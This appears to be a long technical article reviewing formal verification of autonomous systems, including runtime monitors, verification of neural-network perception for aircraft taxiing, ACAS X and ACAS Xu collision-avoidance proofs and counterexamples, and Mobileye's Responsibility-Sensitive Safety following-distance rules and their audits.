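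Waite and colleagues call that controller "pre-verified", although both versions of the earlier study list it as one that Verisig could not finish verifying. The controller they chose for the new proof had already completed 9 of 10 runs safely without a denoiser. They have not driven the car with the denoiser, and they list an experiment on a real platform as future work. In a separate follow-up, Ivanov and others verified a controller for any track built from five kinds of segment, again on a simulation model of the car.

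### Checking the model during the run

Another approach keeps the original proof and adds a runtime monitor. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes the method behind the monitor that Mitsch and colleagues used for ground robots, and illustrates it with a water tank. The tank holds m litres and must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller reads the level x and chooses a net inflow f, which may be at most (m − x)/ε. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f.

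Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.8 litres and ε is half a second. The controller may then add at most 0.4 litres per second. The safety proof shows that every run of the model keeps the level within the tank. A monitor instead checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. ModelPlex derives an arithmetic formula for this check from the model and proves the formula correct, so the monitor only has to plug in numbers.

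If the controller requests 0.6 litres per second, the monitor rejects the command before it takes effect, so the controller doesn't need to be verified. If the controller requests 0.4 and the level half a second later is 10.1, the reading doesn't fit the model and the monitor triggers a fallback action, but the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that the fallback comes in time requires a limit on how far the real tank can depart from the model, and the designer has to leave a margin for that departure. Without such a limit, the monitor still detects deviations at each reading, but it can only reduce the damage.

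Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof down to the executable program in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors check during the run.

A monitor's guarantee also depends on its measurements. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the system is safe if the formula is true of the current measurements and control choices. A monitor for the racing car could search for a position in the hallway that accounts for all 21 distances, but a reflected ray would often rule out every position. The car would then need a fallback, which the proof does not supply. The proof covers only a car at constant throttle, which can steer but not brake.

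### Combining doubtful assumptions

A yes-or-no check is too strict when the sensors are noisy, and not every assumption matters all the time. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The safety proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle's obstacle detector never misses an obstacle and never reports one that isn't there. The assumption about missed obstacles matters only while the detector reports nothing, and the assumption about false alarms matters only while it reports an obstacle. The overall monitor should therefore switch between two lists of assumptions. The printed formula swaps these two assumptions, so a monitor built from it would check the irrelevant one each time.

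In the later experiments on confidence composition, Ruchkin and colleagues used two monitors per system. One estimated the probability that the system was in a state from which the proof succeeded, by simulating many possible states and giving more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. The other tested whether the last few readings were consistent with the equations of motion and the sensor model. The monitors' raw outputs can be overconfident, so the team rescaled them using recorded runs in which they knew whether the assumption held.

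Multiplying the two monitors' outputs predicted safety only a little better than the best single monitor, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 for the toy car and 0.82 against 0.80 for the underwater vehicle. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors scored 0.92 for the underwater vehicle but only 0.76 for the car.

The product could also be overconfident, exceeding the actual rate of safe runs by about 18 percentage points in the worst confidence band in both cases. Their theorem allows for this. If each monitor can be wrong by 0.1, a combined confidence of 0.9 guarantees only a probability of (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.64, that both assumptions hold, and only if the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. The team did not try the method on the racing car, although some of its members had worked on the car.

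### Cameras on the taxiway

Nobody can write a formula for a photograph as they can for a laser ray. Much of the research on this problem uses Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates. For each true position, the table gives the probability of each estimate, counted from a set of labelled images. Combining the table with the controller and the aircraft's motion gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of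 dark ones. A table that pooled equal numbers of both would show about 73%, which is wrong for both conditions. The paper therefore uses a separate table for each condition and derives a bound that covers any sequence of light and dark.

The bound applies only to conditions that somebody has listed and photographed. The model also treats each error as independent of earlier ones, given the aircraft's position. If the dark error rate applied everywhere, ten wrong headings in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 2,300. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, which may make long runs of errors far more common.

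Engineers can also work backwards from a safety requirement to how accurate the network must be. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys such methods. A perception contract states how far the network's estimate may be from the truth in each situation. Engineers prove that an aircraft is safe if the contract holds, then check the contract against labelled images. If the check fails, they can narrow the permitted conditions and try again. For automated landing, this produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle within which the system should be safe. A pilot or regulator can check such ranges much more easily than a claim about pixels.

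The contract is hard to monitor in operation because it refers to the true position, which isn't available to the aircraft. A related method derives a condition on the sequence of estimates alone, which a runtime monitor can check. Mitra and colleagues caution that guarantees based on collected images are valid only within a narrow range of operating conditions.

Other teams train a network to generate the images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that stand for everything else that can vary. Joining it to the controller gives a single network with few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes one such taxiing network, with four inputs. The task is to show that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. This is an open-loop property,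 so proving it does not establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

It is hard to tell which conditions a proof covers when it relies on an ordinary image generator, because the extra numbers the generator takes as input have no physical meaning. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of each quantity, even if the conditions change at every step. The paper's generator reproduced unseen images of taxiways and of an emergency-braking scene more faithfully than older generators up to 130 times its size.

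They ran the closed-loop verification only on the braking task. With an older generator of greyscale images, their procedure classified every part of the starting region as verified or unsafe, whereas the best previous tool had left 38% undecided. With their own generator and colour images, it classified over 80%. The training images came from a simulator, so applying the result to a real car would still require comparing the generated images with photographs from its camera, much as Ivanov and colleagues compared their predicted distances with real scans.

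## Aircraft collision avoidance: verified networks in an unsafe system

The proof about the taxiing network covers a single output but not how the aircraft then moves. Researchers have proved many such open-loop properties for another set of aviation networks, an early prototype for keeping drones clear of other aircraft. Others later checked the closed loop and found that the drone could still come dangerously close to another aircraft.

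The prototype belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS. Large airliners must carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. ACAS Xa, the new version for airliners, also gives vertical advice. ACAS Xu is for drones, and the version researchers studied gave turning advice. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

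The designers of ACAS X had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation, rather than writing the rules by hand. They estimated how aircraft are likely to move after each possible advisory, and set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The result is a huge table of scores. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest entries and issues the advisory with the best score. This makes near collisions rare, but doesn't rule one out in any particular encounter.

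The ACAS Xu table took up over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Policy Compression* proposed replacing it with a neural network, and a later version used 45 small networks that fit in 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

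### A theorem about advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied the airliner version together with its development team. For each advisory they derived a condition L on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. If L holds and the pilot follows the advisory, no near collision occurs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes the theorem as

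`(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol`

This has the same form as the theorem for the automated car. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test `?L` or keeps the current one (`skip`). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and both aircraft move.

The theorem assumes that sensors are exact, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and that the aircraft avoiding it changes only its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight path by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. This assumption is reasonable for a first model, but it excludes an intruder that maneuvers in response to its own collision avoidance system.

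The pilot must start to comply within 5 seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g or more. For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the limits are 3 seconds and a third of g. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. A pilot who reacts at once is 100 ft higher after 5.6 seconds. In the model, the aircraft can accelerate the wrong way at up to a third of g during a delay. In the worst case, a 3-second delay raises the time needed to gain that 100 ft to 17 seconds, and a 5-second delay raises it to 30.

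A theorem about L applies to ACAS X only if the table satisfies L. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the table against L at all 648.6 billion points of its grid, using version 13 of the table and a 3-second delay. At 2.3% of the points, the table's advisory failed the condition although another advisory would have met it. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory meets the condition, so not all of them are safe.

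Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted such points separately in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. With comparable assumptions about the pilot, they examined about 196 billion points where no advisory was yet in force. The table's advisory was a counterexample at 15.0 billion of these, and no advisory would have met the condition at another 11.6 billion. The table's advisory met the condition at the remaining points, about 86% of the total. These are shares of grid points, not of flights, and the grid is finer where aircraft are close together.

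In one counterexample, the own aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft higher, descending at 25 ft/s, and will pass in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the own aircraft climbs 660 ft, the intruder descends to 100 ft above the own aircraft's starting height, and they pass 560 ft apart. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after rising another 68 ft, and the aircraft pass 32 ft apart. ACAS X could still prevent this by changing its advice in time. The development team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already revising the system.

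Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. The condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. After the designers objected, Jeannin and colleagues proved a second theorem with a looser condition, which also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. Under this condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on assumptions about the pilot.

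They call the comparison with the table a test, not a verification. An aircraft in flight is almost always between grid points, where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. The comparison also leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. Even so, one counterexample from the comparison led the developers to improve how the system estimates the time until two aircraft meet.

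The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which derives the explicit form of the safe region automatically. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

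### Proofs about the networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines the 45 networks for drones. Each has 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive value unchanged and output 0 otherwise. If we knew which case applied to every node, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

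Reluplex avoids most case splits by letting a node's output temporarily differ from max(0, input). Consider a tiny network that takes an input x and adds the outputs of two nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). To check whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a sum of at least 0.5, Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5. To make the sum correct, it raises the first node's output to 0.5 as well. That node's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. Now x must be 0.5 and the second node's input −0.5, which fits that node's output of 0. Reluplex has found an answer without trying the cases separately. It splits a node into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the nodes, the remaining ones often have only one possible case.

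To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If there is none, the property holds for every input in the stated range, barring rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

Katz and colleagues tried to verify ten properties. Six held for every network they tested, and a seventh held for 41 of 45, with the other four running out of time. The search for an eighth also ran out of time. A ninth failed on the single network they tested, which confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had already shown. The tenth, that a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, a judgement that had to be made outside the proof.

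One of the six successes is the property that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It held for all 42 networks tested, over distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, own speeds of at least 980 ft/s and intruder speeds of at least 960 ft/s. The aircraft therefore approach each other at about 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same height, they come within 500 ft of each other in at most 0.67 seconds. A strong turn moves the drone only about 12 ft sideways in that time, so the near collision happens even though the network gives the right kind of output for every input in the range.

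Jeannin's condition L also applies to a single advisory, so checking it is an open-loop task. But a separate theorem shows that advisories that always meet L prevent near collisions. Nobody had proved anything similar for the ten properties. Katz and colleagues knew this and suggested combining their method with Jeannin's to verify that the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Later descriptions of these results are easier to misread. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls them "safety properties" of the network that controls the prototype. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites them as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. Both statements are defensible, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the drone was safe.

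### Searching backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop. They assumed that

- the intruder flies straight at constant speed,
- the drone also keeps a constant speed and makes ideal turns,
- the sensors have no noise,
- the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once.

Such favourable assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they strengthen a counterexample because they rule out a poor sensor or a slow response as the cause of the near collision.

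The method places a rounding step in front of the networks. Initially, it rounds positions in steps of 500 ft, speeds in steps of 100 ft/s and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. The aircraft in the model still move smoothly, but the networks receive only a limited number of different inputs. A computer can therefore run the networks on each input instead of reasoning about their ReLU nodes.

Bak and Tran start from the near collisions and work backwards. They divide the unsafe states into 4 areas of position, 11 ranges of own speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 ranges of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for height (level flight or changing altitude). Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 parts. For each part, the algorithm

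1. calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory,
2. runs the networks on the rounded states there and keeps those where a network would have given that advisory,
3. repeats both steps from the states that remain.

If no states remain, the aircraft cannot reach that part. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay this path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart in the replay, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again.

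On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a near collision in the original system within a minute. In one case, the drone is flying at 114 ft/s and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the published starting values imply that the two would pass about 4,300 ft apart if both flew straight. Instead, the networks output a long series of right-turn commands that bring the drone back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds after the first turn the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

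In another case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to escape. A third case takes 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. Shortly before the near collision, the intruder crosses directly behind the drone, so the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the jump in the angle is the likely cause.

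### What could be proved

Since many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried limiting the speeds.

| Speeds | System with rounding | Original networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | Unsafe | Near collisions found |
| Drone at 200 ft/s, intruder at 185 ft/s | Proved safe | No proof |
| Drone at 950–1,000 ft/s | Unsafe | Near collision found at 964.1 ft/s |
| Drone at 1,000–1,200 ft/s | Proved safe | No proof |

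The proof for the fastest drones used a finer grid, covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounding, and only to drones flying at about 1,100 km/h or more, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises.

The model also checks the distance only once a second, so, like Song and colleagues' proofs, it leaves the time between samples unchecked. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran note that the same remedy, using slightly larger sets, would work here. The counterexamples still hold because their near collisions occur at the sampled times.

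In the counterexample at 964.1 ft/s, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they reach the same height, 1.5 ft less than the 500 ft minimum. This disproves the general claim of safety at that speed, but it is much weaker evidence of danger than the case where the drone turns back.

The speeds in the second row come from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). That study used simplified stand-ins for ACAS X because parts of the real system were not public. Unlike Bak and Tran's proof, its closed-loop proof allowed for sensor error and pilot delay, but for the horizontal system it covered only this one pair of speeds.

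### Why simulation missed most of the failures

Earlier developers had tested the prototype in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size for level flight and another 100 for changing altitude, choosing speeds and directions at random from the whole operating range. A level-flight batch contained 17.07 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The average with changing altitude was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

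In the level-flight failures, the drone averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder averaged 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft.) The fastest drone in these failures flew at 452 ft/s, but the backward search found a level-flight case at 882 ft/s.

These rates do not estimate the risk in real traffic, where a slow drone rarely meets an intruder flying near the speed of sound. A regulator might reasonably accept a system that fails only in such encounters, if it prevents many more near collisions than it causes. Because that argument is about average risk, it needs evidence of how often each kind of encounter happens. A proof that the system never fails would not need this evidence, but no such proof is possible for this prototype because it does fail in some encounters.

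### The prototype and the standard

The 45 networks were a research prototype. The published ACAS Xu standard uses lookup tables instead, so Bak and Tran's results are not evidence that a drone built to the standard is unsafe. A committee at RTCA, a US standards body, had approval of the standard on its agenda for September 2020 (RTCA, 2021). EUROCAE, its European counterpart, published the algorithms that December in *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020). The standard's text on GlobalSpec describes a system that helps drones keep well clear of other aircraft as well as avoid collisions.

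The airliner version has changed too, so the counterexamples from version 13 may no longer apply. SESAR JU, a European partnership for air traffic research, used simulations of version 15.3.

The prototype still shows what can go wrong when a proof about a component is taken as proof that the whole system is safe. The networks that turned the drone back towards the intruder all had the proved property about an intruder straight ahead. But the safety claim concerned the distance between two aircraft over about a minute of flight, and no theorem connected the networks' property to that distance.

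A certifier could ask for that connection. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the network proofs with a theorem about the aircraft's motion that determines which properties the networks must have. Another option, suggested by Bak and Tran, is to build the rounding step into the product so that the proof applies to the system that flies. The drone might then perform slightly worse, but the certifier could check every case. With this prototype, the check over the full range of speeds would have failed, usually within a minute.

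## Safe following distance for self-driving cars

The ACAS Xu networks lacked a theorem about the distance between two aircraft, but such a theorem exists for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which specify how much distance a car must keep and what it must do when the gap becomes too small. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

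"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof because road tests take too long. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and the paper argues that society will expect machines to have a death rate a thousand times lower. Testing for one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even then, a car with exactly that death rate would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without a death.

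The claim in RSS is that a car that follows the rules never causes a collision, provided that other road users behave within stated limits. The car can still be in a collision, because when it has others on all sides it cannot stop one of them from steering into it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked.

### The formula

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

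d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | b = 4 m/s² | b = 3 m/s² |
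|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel during the response time at the initial speed | 15 m | 15 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel if the rear car is accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b | Rear car's braking distance, from 31 m/s | 120.1 m | 160.2 m |
| v_f²/2B | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| d | Smallest safe gap | about 79 m | about 119 m |

If the designer assumes the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and they deliver only 3 m/s², the car follows at 79 m when it needs 119 m. In an emergency stop, it can hit the stationary car ahead at about 15 m/s, half its original speed.

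The proof resembles the one for the robot and the wall, except that the wall is now a moving car. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond within ρ and brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous. Cars cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation, and when one begins, the gap is just large enough for this response to prevent a collision. If there are several cars ahead, the rear car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest.

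*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for driving in one lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can run the verified rules in a simulator.

### Not at fault and no collision

On a single lane, the theorem guarantees that a car that responds properly does not hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards. For roads with several lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if every car follows the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's extension of RSS to driver assistance, likewise offers its guarantees "when all agents comply with RSS". Today's roads don't meet this condition, because human drivers often follow more closely than RSS allows.

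For one self-driving car among human drivers, the remaining guarantee is mostly about fault. RSS assigns responsibility for a collision to whoever failed to respond properly. The theorem shows that if two cars collide, at least one broke a rule, so if the self-driving car kept the rules, the other driver is responsible.

The difference matters most for people outside the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), with the response time and braking of the first example, the safe distance is 35 m. If she steps out 20 m ahead, the car may still be moving at 11 m/s when it hits her, and this collision is consistent with every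 theorem in the paper.

RSS requires the car to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. But the car plans its escape by predicting that the other driver will continue as before, and no theorem guarantees that an escape exists.

Some critics thought RSS was a way to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that human judgment includes avoiding accidents "and not merely avoiding blame". Under RSS, a car may cross a solid line to escape a crash, and a green light does not entitle it to hit a vehicle blocking the junction. Shashua challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS assigns blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye had found none in 37 types of crash, which account for 99.4% of the 6 million crashes in a US study.

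That is decent evidence that the definition of fault is sensible. It doesn't show how many of those crashes a car using RSS would have avoided, which presumably matters more to pedestrians.

The guarantee about fault also depends on the physical assumptions. If ice prevents the rear car from braking at b, the car has broken the rule and is at fault, even if its software worked correctly.

### The audit of 2019

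In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what must be true of real cars and roads for the following-distance formula to work. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found one kind of collision that it doesn't account for. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast.

The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has the better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two collide before stopping. For example, a car at 35 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 25 m/s. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s², with the same response time as before. The formula gives a safe gap of 20.6 m, but with that gap the car hits the moving lorry with a speed difference of about 7 m/s. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula gives 26.9 m. The original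 proof assumes that b is smaller than B, but this condition appears only in the middle of the proof, not in the statement of the result.

Most of the audit concerns b, the braking that the rear car can rely on. On a flat road, friction limits b to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road and g is 9.8 m/s². On ice with μ = 0.1, that is about 1 m/s². If the ice is on a 10% downhill slope, gravity pulls the car forward by about the same amount, so the car doesn't slow down and no following distance is large enough.

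Bends also reduce b, because the tyres need some of their grip to turn the car. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 300 m requires 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If wet tyres can supply 4 m/s² in total, only √(4² − 3²), or about 2.6 m/s², is left for braking. The safe gap in the first example then rises from 79 m to about 141 m.

The condition of the car matters too. Brakes work less well when they overheat or get wet, and tyres lose tread. Like the wall robot, a car could test its brakes during the drive, as Koopman and colleagues suggest, but this would miss a fault that first appears during an emergency stop.

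B is even harder for the rear car to estimate, because it depends on the leading car, whose owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this holds for every vehicle on the road. The first example used 8 m/s², which is below 1 g, and raising B to 9.8 m/s² adds 10 m to the gap. The leading car can also stop faster than any brakes allow if it hits something, such as a fallen boulder.

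The values of b and B can also be wrong at the same time. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. An average friction value for that stretch of road would be wrong for both cars.

Finally, the formula assumes the gap and both speeds are known. In the first example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the computed gap almost 4 m too short. Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance of a run of bad readings. Collecting enough readings to push that chance below one in a billion per hour might take longer than the car has to react.

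Mobileye treats perception separately from RSS. According to its safety methodology, it uses one subsystem with cameras and another with radar and laser scanners, and multiplies the probabilities that each misses an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such redundancy reduces the data needed for validation from a billion hours to about 100,000. If each subsystem fails once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail at once about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one subsystem's failures have a cause, such as heavy snow, that also defeats the other, both fail at once about every 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often. The independence of the subsystems therefore needs its own evidence, which the RSS proof does not supply.

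### Why cautious numbers don't solve this

A designer could assume that the following car has poor brakes and the car in front has excellent ones. Koopman and colleagues calculated the resulting gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. The gaps grow quickly as the assumed difference in braking increases.

| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most 0.7 g | At most 1 g | No limit |
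|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 27 m | 41 m | 72 m |
| 0.3 g | 86 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 682 m | 695 m | 727 m |

If there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat it as stationary. The two-second rule taught to human drivers gives a following distance of 50 m at 25 m/s (90 km/h).

A motorway lane would carry less traffic if every car kept the gaps of the first example instead of following the two-second rule. If cars are 5 m long and drive at 30 m/s, about 1,660 pass each hour under the two-second rule, 1,280 with gaps of 79 m, and 870 with gaps of 119 m.

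A single cautious car has a different problem, because other drivers move into the space in front of it. Under Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car that is closer than the safe distance brakes until it has restored that distance or stopped. In dense traffic, each merging car would make it drop back and open up room for another. Changing lanes is also difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed, because a car waiting for such a gap would block traffic.

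Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into small segments, such as a flat, dry highway at 54–56 mph or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers would prove a safe distance for the worst case within each segment and test that case physically. On the road, the car would estimate which segment it is in and use that segment's distance. It could also change its distance early when it expects conditions to change, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

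This keeps the proof exact within each segment and moves the uncertainty into the choice of segment, much as Peper and colleagues separate the risk within a model from the probability that the model still applies. It seems the best available compromise, although Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching to future work. Sudden changes remain a problem, because a car following at 41 m on a dry road cannot open a 695 m gap once its tyres are on ice.

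### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. They don't claim that there is one correct set of values. A higher B means fewer surprises but slower traffic, and they think society should make that choice openly. Mobileye compares this to setting a speed limit, which already defines how much risk is reasonable. Dagan (2019), a Mobileye executive, suggested that the rules could become a binding contract between road users if regulators endorsed them.

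This is a good answer to the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, because people can argue about a published value of B, and after a crash an investigator can check whether the front car exceeded it. The answer works less well for b. A regulator can decide how hard drivers may expect the car ahead to brake, but somebody has to measure how hard a car can brake on a wet bend.

IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses part of the problem. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts assuming that others could jump sideways into the road at any moment with assuming only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The standard takes the second approach. According to IEEE's working group, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. In a following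 scenario, for example, a developer would have to consider how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard also describes ways to check that a model accounts for these assumptions.

The developer still chooses the value of each assumption. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to express the assumptions as limits on how other road users move, and set those limits themselves from driving data. IEEE (2024) has since published guidance, IEEE 3321, on choosing such values, updating them as a situation develops and validating them. The working group warns that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE also approved an amendment to the original standard in 2025.

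The standard covers the behaviour of other road users. Of the four parameters in the following-distance formula, only B describes another road user. The standard does not cover the rear car's response time, acceleration or braking, or the errors of its sensors. A developer could therefore meet the standard in full and still overestimate its own car's braking.

### What developers claim now

Mobileye still makes a strong claim for RSS. Its methodology sets a target of zero failures for the part of the system that makes driving decisions, and states that accidents will "never be caused by the AV agent". It counts perception errors separately. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the complete system to fail no more often than human drivers and to avoid unreasonable risks, with the company open about where it draws the line.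 The first requirement is a statistical claim that a proof about driving rules cannot establish. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on Shashua's 2025 presentation, lists RSS as the method for planning errors, one of four types of error that the company's safety architecture covers.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. If the connection adds 0.1 s to the response time, the safe gap in the first example grows by almost 5 m.

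*Argus* (2025) describes a safety filter for a neural-network driver. It guarantees that the car does not run into a vehicle ahead while the filter is in control. Hazard detection relies on "accurate perception and dynamics" and covers only a defined list of hazards. When a takeover is necessary, the guarantee also allows the car to be in an unsafe state until the next update.

Mobileye's system is already being tested on public roads. According to Mobileye (2026), vehicles with its Mobileye Drive system account for more than 60% of Germany's valid permits for testing Level 4 cars, which drive without human supervision under set conditions. The company also plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026).

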